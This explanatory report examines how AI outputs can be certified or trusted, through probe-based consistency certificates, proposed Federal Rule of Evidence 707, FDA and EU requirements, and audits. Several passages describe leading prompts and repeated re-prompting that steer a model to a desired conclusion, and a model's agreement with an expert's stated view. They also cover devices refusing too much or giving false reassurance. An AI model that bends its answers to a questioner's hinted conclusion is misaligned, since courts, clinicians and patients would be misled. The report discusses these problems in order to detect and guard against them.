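That is a real improvement on 80%, but it falls well short of the nurse's 99% threshold. The output starts with four-to-one odds of being right, and passing the test multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.3, or three, to give 12 to one. The nurse needs 99 to one. To reach that, the test would have to let through no more than about 3.6% of wrong outputs, or the system would have to be right 97% of the time before anyone ran the test.

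A failed test can be more informative than a pass. In the same example, 140 of the 220 outputs that fail are wrong. A failed output is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, which gives the nurse good reason to send that caller to a doctor.

If some mistakes are stable under every kind of change, they pass every test, and a second and third test add much less than the first. Multiplying the odds for three tests of this quality gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 108 to one, which is above the threshold. But that calculation assumes that a wrong output that passes one test is as likely as any other wrong output to fail the next.

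### Mistakes that survive every rewording

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how common such mistakes are. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from three sets of professional finance exams and one set of calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, including reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating and adding irrelevant text, with three variants of each. An answer counted as steady if its consistency score across the original and the variants was at least 0.8 out of 1. These are the results for all 23,170 combinations of a question and a type of change:

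| | Steady | Unsteady |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 |

About 93% of right answers pass this test, and so do 60% of wrong ones. A pass raises the chance that an answer is right from 91.3% to 94.2%. The previous example used invented figures that were more favorable to the test, with 30% of wrong outputs passing.

A stricter test barely helps, because about 58% of the wrong answers still passed when Zhang and colleagues required perfect consistency. In 78% of the steady mistakes, the model had given the identical wrong answer to every variant. Asking a second model isn't dependable either, because the two models shared about 3.5 times as many steady mistakes as they would have if their errors were unrelated. A mistaken answer key would produce the same pattern, since two models that were both right would both appear steadily wrong. The exam questions had been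 professionally validated, so errors in the key probably don't explain most of the 1,213 cases, but they could explain some.

The evidence comes from one field, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold in medicine or law. Filtering by consistency removed about a third of the error rate, so they don't dismiss it. They recommend that, before trusting the filter in a new field, users measure how many mistakes it lets through on a small sample with known answers. They also want the error rate among the certified answers published next to the consistency score.

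A hospital could follow that advice using past calls that doctors have graded. The laptop question may have no answer key, in which case nobody can calculate what share of bad recommendations would pass. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that the certificate is hardest to evaluate where it is most useful. They also accept that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for everything, and that more probing wouldn't reveal the mistake. They suggest first testing each model on a varied set of questions and rejecting any that gets the same category on nearly all of them. This would catch a model whose answers are steady on every subject, but it would miss one whose answers vary sensibly about laptops and are consistently wrong about ketoacidosis.

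They also reply that better models seem to make the problem smaller. Within each model family, the more capable models' certificates came closer to the experts' categories. We can't tell from the study whether those models made fewer systematic errors or were just less erratic. Althoubi's result is some reason for caution, because a model that reasons more may also make its mistakes more consistently.

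Wu and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their measure, C3: "a model can be consistent and still wrong." They offer it as an aid to diagnosis and say it shouldn't replace human oversight or expert knowledge.

### How the number of probes affects the category

A certificate that permits no reversals becomes harder to earn with every added probe. If a model has a 5% chance of reversing on each of 30 independent probes, whatever the question, it will pass all of them only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). After just the ten repetitions at T0, 40% of its recommendations would receive No Warrant, even though it has a clear preference in each case.

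Splitting the 30 probes into 10, 4, 8 and 8 gives the categories such a model would receive on 100 questions. They are close to what GPT-5.4-mini received in the study:

| | No Warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reversals, 5% per probe | 51 | 16 | 11 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 |

Evidence that the certificate measures anything therefore has to come from its match with the experts and with human consensus, not from the spread of categories. Random reversals wouldn't produce that match. For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation with consensus was 0.520, so its reversals were far from random. Still, some recommendations may have dropped a category because of a single stray answer.

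Vardi and Sedoc mainly discuss the risk of using too few probes, which can only make warrant look stronger than it is, because the tester may miss the variation that would have caused a reversal. If one reasonable refinement in a hundred reverses the recommendation, eight probes chosen at random will miss it 92% of the time. But adding probes to find that refinement also gives a sound recommendation more chances to fail by accident.

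Vardi and Sedoc recognise that a probe can draw an unusual response, and they suggest repeating it to see whether the reversal persists. If the tester asked each of the 30 probes three times and took the majority answer, the model that randomly reverses its answer 5% of the time would pass all of them in 80% of tests instead of 21%. This triples the number of queries and requires turning the randomness on in every tier, but Vardi and Sedoc mostly turned it off after T0 and asked each altered question once.

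Another remedy is to report how many probes failed instead of whether any did. Vardi and Sedoc tried two such graded scores, and both correlated significantly with human consensus in all seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, for which the four categories had shown no clear link. A hospital using such a score would have to decide in advance how many reversals to tolerate and which kinds, since one reversal in 30 is trivial if it concerns a synonym but serious if it concerns patients with diabetes.

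### Using the reversals

Vardi and Sedoc see the certificate mainly as a way to direct attention to whatever remains unresolved, and for that purpose the content of a reversal matters more than the category. They don't intend the certificate to settle whether someone should act. The same category might be enough for a low-stakes decision that is easy to undo and far too little for a dangerous one.

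Suppose the nurse asks whether an adult who has been vomiting since the afternoon can wait until morning, and the system answers yes. Some refinements should reverse that advice, such as adding that the caller has diabetes and is breathing fast. A sound system would therefore earn Conditional Warrant at best. Strong Warrant would be alarming, because it would mean either that the system doesn't account for diabetes or that none of the probes included it. The nurse can use the reversal to decide what to ask the caller next. This works even if nobody knows how often the system is right, provided the system treats diabetes as relevant.

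It also depends on a probe that mentions diabetes. The study's generic procedure asks a language model for eight narrower versions of the context, and these may not mention diabetes. Vardi and Sedoc suggest that organisations use specialist knowledge to write their own probes and let users add others. The hospital's doctors could write a list of probes for each common complaint, and the software could run them all before the nurse sees the recommendation.

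## Machine output as evidence in court

Suppose a nurse relies on a triage system and tells a caller with diabetes to wait, and the caller suffers lasting harm. If the caller sues the hospital, each side may want to show the jury an AI system's opinion on whether the nurse was at fault. US courts have established tests for such opinions from human experts, but it isn't clear that those tests apply to AI output.

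### How courts test expert opinions

Most witnesses describe what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions on matters that jurors can't easily judge, so the judge first decides whether an opinion is reliable enough for the jury to hear. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court excluded an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. Under *Frye*, the method behind an opinion must be generally accepted in its field. Some states, including New York, still follow *Frye*.

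In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the general-acceptance test of *Frye v. United States* (1923) for federal trials and told judges to examine an expert's method themselves. It suggested they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has passed peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this duty to testimony from experts who aren't scientists, such as engineers and accountants.

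Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets four requirements. The party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

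### The gap and the proposed rule

If a doctor testifies that the nurse was at fault based on an AI system's analysis, Rule 702 covers the doctor's use of the system. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, describes two ways a party might avoid that scrutiny. The party could offer the output through a lay witness who merely "pressed the button", as might happen with a facial recognition match, or submit it with a written certification under Rule 902(13), which shows that the record is authentic but not that it is correct. The hearsay rule probably doesn't provide that scrutiny either, because it protects the right to cross-examine whoever made a statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

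Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. As published, it covers "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met requirements (a) to (d) of Rule 702. The rule exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

Under the committee note, an official commentary on the rule, judges should consider whether the training data represents the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to those in which it was used. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result, although validation studies that show a low error rate can make up for this.

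Some legal scholars would be stricter. They argue, in excerpts reprinted in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), that *Daubert* requires a judge to assess the method as well as its results, so a judge who can't trace how a neural network reached its conclusion should exclude that conclusion. One example is a program that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background of the husky pictures. A validation study using similar pictures would have shown a low error rate and missed the fault. But a study that included huskies on grass would have exposed it without anyone explaining the network, so the example supports choosing test cases carefully at least as much as requiring an explanation.

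The note gives no figure for a low error rate, and "more likely than not" is a much lower standard than 95% confidence. If a judge takes "reliable" to mean an error rate below 1% and initially treats every possible error rate as equally likely, then after 68 test cases without an error, it is slightly more likely than not that the system's error rate is below 1%. Reaching 95% confidence under the same assumptions takes 298 error-free cases. Judges don't calculate like this, but the difference shows that a court could properly admit an output on evidence too weak for a hospital's certificate.

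### From publication to possible shelving

According to the law firm Proskauer, the advisory committee voted 8–1 on May 2, 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and its parent body, the Standing Committee, approved publication for comment on June 10. The comment period ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026.

Lawyers were sceptical of the draft rule on AI-created evidence when the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard witnesses on January 15, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026). The committee scheduled a second hearing for January 29, with witnesses from the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Association for Justice, among others. Of the 59 written comments on the rule, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

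On May 7 the committee discussed a revised draft but decided not to publish it for another round of comments. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that members wanted time to digest a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and to organise a symposium of litigators and technologists. The committee scheduled the symposium for October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* proposed topics for it, including whether the parties can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

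On November 3, 2026, Overley reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the Rule 707 project. He cited concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The rule is therefore still a draft that binds no court, and it may never be adopted.

### Whether the rule is needed

The Department of Justice told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in May that the problem had yet to appear in court. In written testimony for the committee's January hearing, Thomas Allman, a retired corporate lawyer, said he had searched the case law and found no example of a party offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. He also quoted a legal blog's argument that parties have little reason to try, since a lay witness who couldn't explain the technology would do badly under cross-examination.

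Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders already see such evidence. She distinguished a tool that copies the contents of a phone from one that also finds patterns or infers relationships in the data, which an expert would normally do. Both accounts could be accurate, because a search of published rulings would miss evidence that nobody challenged, and many criminal cases end in a guilty plea before a judge rules on anything.

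The American College of Trial Lawyers supports proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, arguing that AI outputs often function like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. eDiscovery Today's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) reports that Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman also wrote in support, partly to answer the many negative comments.

### Objections to the text

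Many critics share the rule's aim but object to its wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define "machine" and that, read literally, "machine-generated evidence" includes a computer printout. The American Association for Justice (2026) doubts that courts would consistently keep the rule to its intended scope. The published text partly addresses the printout objection because it covers only output that would count as expert opinion if a witness gave it, which excludes a printed bank balance. Lawyers could still argue at length over which outputs qualify.

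The revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and borrows a definition from a 2020 statute, covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Department of Justice objected because the department uses a different definition. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, had suggested "machine opinions" in its comment. That term distinguishes systems that infer, such as a diagnostic system, from instruments that only measure, such as a thermometer. It has a clear advantage because it follows the reason for the rule and wouldn't need revising whenever the technology changed.

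A more serious objection is that the rule could encourage what it is meant to prevent. Lawyers for Civil Justice argues that lawyers would read "may admit" as permission and treat the four requirements as a checklist for bringing in machine opinions without an expert. After publication, the committee added to the note a warning that this would be difficult, but a note can't change the text of a rule. The Washington Legal Foundation also thinks the text would encourage unreliable evidence. The revised draft largely meets this objection by ordinarily requiring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence and allowing other proof only in exceptional circumstances. But the expert has to satisfy only the judge, so the jury might still see an opinion that no witness has defended in front of them.

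Judges may also struggle to assess training data. Lawyers for Civil Justice asks how much data is enough, what happens if it is biased, and how a court can examine an algorithm that is a trade secret. In the warning it added to the note, the committee concedes that it may be very difficult to show that the data is sufficient and unbiased without an expert. Testing the system on cases with known answers avoids part of the problem, because a tester can count errors without seeing the training data.

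Polenberg (2026), in *Public Comment on Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, predicts that the rule would lead parties to hire competing experts to argue about a system's design, training and updates, even when the output concerns a minor fact. The expense would hurt poorer litigants most. Without the rule, though, the other side may have to pay an expert to challenge an output that nobody has shown to be reliable. It seems fairer for the party that chose to use the output to pay.

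### One model, two opposite opinions

Suppose both sides in the caller's lawsuit give the same model the same recording and medical records. The caller's lawyer asks it to explain why a competent nurse would have sent her to hospital at once. The hospital's lawyer asks it to explain why the advice to wait was reasonable. The two answers differ on whether the nurse was at fault, and each side offers its printout as evidence through an assistant who typed the question.

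These invented figures show how the model performs on past calls for which a panel of doctors has agreed whether the nurse was at fault:

| Prompt | Finds fault when the nurse was at fault | Finds fault when she was not |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% |
| Caller's | 98% | 80% |
| Hospital's | 20% | 2% |

If the jury begins with even odds, a finding of fault from the neutral question raises the probability of fault to 90%, but the same finding from the caller's prompt raises it only to 55% (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80)). The hospital's printout alone lowers it from 50% to 45%. If the two answers vary independently, the parties would get opposite opinions in 79% of cases whether or not the nurse was at fault, so the jury learns nothing from the two printouts together.

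Both parties could still cite a validation study that found the model right 90% of the time, because the study used neutral questions. A judge who considered only the model, under requirement (c), would have to treat the two printouts alike. The difference between them falls under requirement (d), whether someone applied the method reliably to this case. It is also relevant to *Daubert*'question about standards, since a fixed procedure for wording questions would be a standard controlling the model's use.

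Neither version of Rule 707 mentions prompts, and neither does the note to either version. The published note says requirement (b) should focus on "the information entered into the process or system", which could include a prompt. The revised note omits that sentence, but it directs judges to ask what records a system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. It also suggests that an opponent might discredit an output by showing inconsistencies, as the hospital could do here with its own printout. A careful judge could therefore use the rule against a leading prompt, but it is also possible to apply every point in the revised note without reading the prompt.

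Polenberg accepts that repeated prompting can steer a system towards a preferred conclusion, but thinks judges can already deal with this. He says it affects how much weight an output deserves and doesn't turn the output into expert testimony. An opponent can enter the same inputs, try other systems and show the jury how the answers vary. Under Rule 403, a judge can also exclude evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. These tools are useful if the opponent has the prompt, access to the same version of the model and enough money to run the tests.

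### How courts treat suggestion in human witnesses

Polenberg compares AI outputs with eyewitness identifications, which juries hear even though research has shown how often memory fails. The leading case on suggestive identification is *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977). An undercover officer bought heroin from a man in a doorway and described the seller to a colleague, who left the officer a single photograph. Two days after the sale, the officer identified the man in the photograph as the seller. Showing him only one photograph was suggestive, but the Supreme Court considered the identification reliable and therefore allowed it.

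Judges applying *Manson* weigh the harm done by the suggestion against five signs of reliability: how well the witness could see the person, how closely the witness paid attention, how accurate the witness's earlier description was, how certain the witness is, and how much time passed between the crime and the identification. In that case, the officer had stood within two feet of the seller for two or three minutes, and he described the seller before he saw the photograph.

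The comparison doesn't entirely support Polenberg, because under *Manson*, a judge screens some suggestive evidence before the jury hears it. But that screening rests on a defendant's constitutional right to due process, and in *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012) the Supreme Court limited it to suggestive circumstances that the police arranged. It doesn't cover a private litigant's prompt, so *Manson* can only be a model for how judges might treat prompts.

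Some of its five signs would transfer badly to language models. Certainty is doubtful evidence even with people, since suggestion can make a witness more confident, and a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right. The accuracy of the earlier description has a better counterpart, which is the answer the model gives before anyone hints at a conclusion. A court can get that answer even after a leading prompt, because a new conversation with the same version of the model needn't contain any trace of the old one. A judge therefore has less need to guess how much the suggestion mattered than with a witness, whose memory can't be restored to its state before the photograph.

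Lawyers also choose human experts who agree with them, and they generally let those experts know what they hope to hear. The other side can expose this by questioning the expert about it in front of the jury. Nobody can cross-examine a printout, so the record of how a party obtained it matters more.

### Disclosing the prompts

A New York court faced this problem in *Matter of Weber* (2024), which Allman describes in his testimony. An expert had used Microsoft Copilot for financial calculations and argued that this was generally accepted in his field. He couldn't recall what he had typed, and the court's own Copilot queries didn't produce repeatable answers. The court refused to credit the calculations. It also said that lawyers must give notice before offering AI-generated evidence, and that the evidence should first go through a *Frye* hearing.

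An expert who uses AI only as a check may have less difficulty getting testimony admitted. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules summarises in its agenda book, an engineer finished his report on a tool's design and then used ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The judge admitted his testimony because it rested on decades of experience and his own analysis. That is a sensible reason to admit the engineer's opinion, but ChatGPT's agreement is still weak evidence that he was right, because a system that has just read an expert's conclusion may agree with it because the expert holds it.

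Access to prompts depends partly on who wrote them. Under federal rules, an expert hired to testify must disclose the facts or data behind the opinion, which arguably include the prompts. Lawyers' prompts have more protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated prompts written by lawyers preparing a lawsuit as protected work product because they reflected the lawyers' thinking. Polenberg expects parties to seek prompts, settings and version histories through ordinary discovery, the pretrial exchange of documents. He adds that this may reveal more than the disclosure rules for experts would.

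A proposal in Ontario would require parties to disclose the AI system and prompts they used. The opposing lawyer could then see whether a prompt was leading and run it again. But a party can also mislead a court with a neutral prompt by repeating it until the model gives the desired answer. If a model asked about a hospital's care finds no fault in 90% of runs, a lawyer who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one finding of fault. Disclosure therefore has to cover the discarded attempts too, but work-product protection is most likely to hide those.

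With a full record, the judge could ask both sides to agree on a neutral question and run it many times on the same version of the model. The judge could also check whether a party's prompt would have produced the same opinion whatever the facts. Lawyers for Civil Justice cites a similar check in litigation over the diabetes drug Avandia, in which an analysis replaced the inputs to an expert's statistical model with irrelevant ones, including monthly beef production and the flow of the Colorado River. The model still produced positive and statistically significant relationships. The hospital could likewise give the AI system the caller's prompt with records of calls that doctors agree the nurse handled well. If the system found fault with four out of five, as in the table, the jury would have good reason to give its opinion of this call very little weight.

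## Certification by regulators and independent auditors

A regulator can set a standard before anyone relies on an AI system, whereas judges usually see an output after somebody has relied on it and rule on one case at a time. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted a standard for AI models that help show whether a drug is safe, effective and properly made.

### The FDA's seven steps

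FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for sponsors, the companies that develop and sell drugs, to show that a model is credible for a stated context of use. FDA gives the example of an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. FDA's example stops at step 3, so the entries for steps 4 to 7 are invented.

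| Step | Drug A |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay in hospital? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The model sorts participants by their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and nothing else decides who goes home |
| 3. Assess the model risk | High |
| 4. Plan the evidence | Take participants from a different trial; pass only if none of 299 people the model calls low-risk had the reaction |
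| 5. Carry out the plan | Two of the 299 had it |
| 6. Report the results and any deviations | Two reactions; the sponsor left out 12 people with missing laboratory values |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Not for this use |

Model risk in step 3 combines two factors. *Model influence* is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how serious a wrong decision would be. Both are high for Drug A, because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and a participant sent home could have the reaction far from treatment. In FDA's other example, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injectable Drug B is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is also high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, which makes model influence low and model risk medium.

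The consequence corresponds to *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong output. Influence reflects how much the sponsor relies on the model instead of checking it. Extra evidence reduces influence only if it could catch the model's mistakes. For example, if one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 50 per batch, the sample has only a 5% chance of including a bad one. Sampling would catch a fault that affects the whole batch, but the manufacturer still depends almost entirely on the camera to catch occasional bad vials.

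FDA sets no numerical pass mark, but it says acceptance criteria should be stricter for riskier models and encourages sponsors to discuss their plans with the agency before carrying them out. The goal of the invented plan for Drug A is to show that fewer than 1% of the people sent home would have the reaction. With two reactions in 299 people, the true rate could be as high as 2.1%.

A failure at step 7 doesn't have to end the project. The sponsor could have a doctor review each case, which would reduce the model's influence, or keep low-risk participants in hospital for a few hours as a precaution. It could also collect more data, try another kind of model, or narrow the context of use. If it retrains the model on data from the 299 people, it needs new people for the next test, because FDA wants test data to be independent of the data used in development.

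When a person works with the model, FDA wants the sponsor to test the two together. It also suggests repeatability studies, but its list of evaluation activities doesn't include rewording a prompt. This omission hardly matters for Drug A, whose model takes laboratory values, but it would matter for a language model that reads reports of side effects, since FDA lists handling such reports as a use.

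The document was still a draft on August 24, 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal duties. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told her it was unclear who now leads FDA-wide work on AI.

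### A liver-biopsy reader that passed

Regulators have accepted one AI tool for a narrow use in drug trials. AIM-NASH, made by PathAI, grades liver biopsies from people with MASH, a fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted it in early 2025. The FDA qualified it on December 8, 2025, the first time the agency had qualified an AI drug development tool (FDA, 2025).

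A pathologist grades each liver biopsy for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen cells (ballooning, 0 to 2), and scarring (0 to 4). Trials use these grades to choose participants and to judge whether a drug worked. Pathologists often disagree, and the same pathologist may grade a slide differently on a second reading.

Such errors can hide a drug's effect. Suppose 40% of patients on a drug truly improve, compared with 20% on a placebo, and the reader misjudges a fifth of the patients who improved and a fifth of those who did not. The trial will then record improvement in 44% of the drug group and 32% of the placebo group. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the trial needs about three times as many patients to detect it.

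Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) reports that the tool learned from more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. One part of the tool marks features such as fat on a slide image, and another turns the pattern into grades. PathAI set acceptance criteria in advance, checked the tool on slides held out of training, and then locked it.

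EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the validation tests that came next. They covered the program on its own, digital slides against glass ones, the markings that direct a pathologist to parts of the slide, and finally the tool under its intended conditions of use. Most of the tests compared three sets of biopsy grades: the ground truth, set by a panel of two readers with a third to settle disagreements; grades from other pathologists working individually; and grades from AIM-NASH.

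PathAI measured agreement with the panel by *weighted kappa*:

*κ* = 1 − (average disagreement observed / average disagreement expected by chance).

The version of *κ* it used counts a two-grade error as twice as bad as a one-grade error. If a reader is 0.3 grades from the panel on average and would be 1.0 grades away by chance, *κ* is 0.7. Correcting for chance matters because a reader who always answered "2" would often agree with the panel in a trial where most biopsies are a 2.

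The tool only had to be *non-inferior* to the pathologists, meaning no worse than they were by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the tool's kappa is 0.05 higher than the pathologists', with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.12. The tool is non-inferior because the interval rules out a shortfall of 0.1, but it hasn't been shown to be superior because the interval includes zero.

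AIM-NASH was non-inferior to individual pathologists on fat and scarring, and superior on inflammation and ballooning, the features on which pathologists disagree most. The comparison shows that the tool is closer to the panel than a typical pathologist is, but not that the panel is right. This limitation matters less in a drug trial, because trials already use such panels, and a bias that affects both arms equally may not distort the comparison between them.

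EMA kept one central pathologist in charge of grading with AIM-NASH. The pathologist confirms that the sample is fit to grade, looks for anything else of note, and accepts or rejects each of the tool's grades. A pathologist who accepted every grade would add little protection, so it is important that the final validation tested the tool in its intended conditions. The certificate also specifies a scanner, the Aperio AT2. A different scanner could alter the image and therefore the grade. Fixing the scanner removes this source of variation, just as fixing the order of options would remove one from a triage system.

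### A sepsis model that hospitals used first

Hospitals have not always waited for evidence of this kind before adopting a model. Hundreds of them adopted a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic Systems, which supplies many American hospitals with their patient-record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) later checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

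Epic had reported a discrimination (AUROC) between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. A hospital could have lowered the threshold to miss fewer cases, but this would have caused more false alarms.

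This is one hospital's experience with an early version, so it is weak evidence about current sepsis models. But Epic produced its figures itself, in other settings, so a hospital that relied on them had no independent evidence of how the model performed on its own patients.

### What European law will require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout the system's life. They must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The system must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, including those that arise when it interacts with people. The article also covers deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model fail.

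The Act therefore comes close to naming adversarial elicitation. Whether it covers a nurse's leading question is open to interpretation. A regulator could treat the question as an error arising from interaction with a person, but a provider could reply that the nurse made no error and the system did as she asked.

The EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. For most uses on that list, the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the provider assess its own system. But a triage program would usually count as a medical device too, and then a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved, would normally assess it. The hospital should find out who assessed the system, because "conforms to the AI Act" could mean either.

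Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need approval. One reason was a shortage of technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the standards that would define "appropriate" in testable terms. Without those standards, two assessors could apply Article 15 to the same triage system and accept very different error rates.

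### Independent audits

Some auditors have proposed their own requirements without waiting for the standards. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter criticised the draft AI Act for settling for paperwork on the assumption that performance guarantees were unrealistic, and warned that this would create an illusion of trust. They argued that an assessment needs a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a statistical test on independent random samples from that domain.

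For the hospital, the domain might be "calls from adults to this night line", with the nurse's threshold as the minimum and a random sample of recorded calls as the test. The main limit of the approach is that it needs such a precise domain, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything people might ask a general chatbot.

The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA has built an audit catalogue around this idea. The catalogue also covers secure software development, ethics and data privacy. A Swiss scheme developed by the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the certifier CertX sets objectives for reliability, transparency, safety and security, and human oversight, then matches them with technical methods and measures that produce evidence. It gives an auditor a wider view of how a system was built and who supervises it, but functional trustworthiness is closer to the nurse's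 question of how often the advice is wrong.

Neither scheme treats the wording of questions as a separate category. A random sample of real calls would include leading questions as often as nurses ask them, so the measured error rate would include their effect. But the auditor wouldn't learn how large that effect was, and the result would no longer hold if nurses began to question the system differently. To measure the effect, the auditor would need to test paired versions of the same case that differ only in how the question is worded.

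Other audits don't assess outputs at all. Those under Illinois's SB 315 concern AI developers, so the nurse couldn't tell from a clean audit whether a piece of triage advice is right.

### A proposal that tests the wording

The FDA has come closest to making such tests part of certification. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and is accepting comments until October 19.

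Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten groups of tests that FDA is considering. One group repeats the same input, paraphrases it, changes the order of the information and extends the conversation. Another uses hostile prompts and emotional manipulation, and penalises a device that refuses too much. A third checks whether a device recognises an emergency or offers false reassurance, though sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure. Developers would test the finished product, with its instructions and filters, because the underlying model may behave differently without them.

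After these tests, a developer would confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Options include testing the device on past patient records, running it silently while doctors make the decisions, and conducting a clinical trial. For outputs with no single right answer, FDA suggests comparison with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The median clinician is the more relevant comparison for the nurse if the alternative to the system is an ordinary doctor on call, but a device could pass that comparison even if half of all clinicians would do better.

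How much testing a device needs would depend on how directly it guides or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A risk score for heart disease is less directive than advice to go to hospital, and adding "talk to your doctor" to that advice wouldn't make it less directive. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that tools for patients might count as riskier than tools for professionals, since patients are less able to judge an answer. On that reasoning, a chatbot that advised callers directly would need stronger evidence than the same system used by a nurse. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require.

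### What an update does to a certificate

AIM-NASH's certificate covers only the locked version. EMA encourages PathAI to improve the tool, but a major change, such as adding a substantial amount of training data, might require EMA to qualify it again. EMA has no procedure for minor changes after qualification, so PathAI and the drug companies that use the tool must document them in each application to market a drug. These rules keep the evidence applicable to the tool in use, but improvements take longer to reach trials.

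FDA's draft is more flexible. After a change, a sponsor would consider the model's risk and how much its performance had changed, then repeat the necessary steps. For medical devices, FDA can also approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer states what it will change and how it will test the result. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, reports that FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices on August 18, 2025. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider specified at the first assessment. Other substantial changes require a new assessment. Certificates from notified bodies expire after four or five years, depending on the type of system.

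A hospital can make retesting less work by comparing versions. Suppose it runs the old and new versions of a triage system on 10,000 past calls, with randomness turned off and "emergency" and "can wait" as the only possible answers. If the versions disagree on 120 calls, doctors need to grade only those 120 to find out whether the error rate rose or fell across the 10,000. If three doctors each spend five minutes on every call they grade, that takes 30 hours of doctors' time instead of 2,500. If the new version is right on 75 of the 120 and wrong on 45, its error rate is 0.3 percentage points lower. The hospital should still look at the 45, because if 40 of them are emergencies that the old version caught, the new version could be more dangerous despite its lower error rate.

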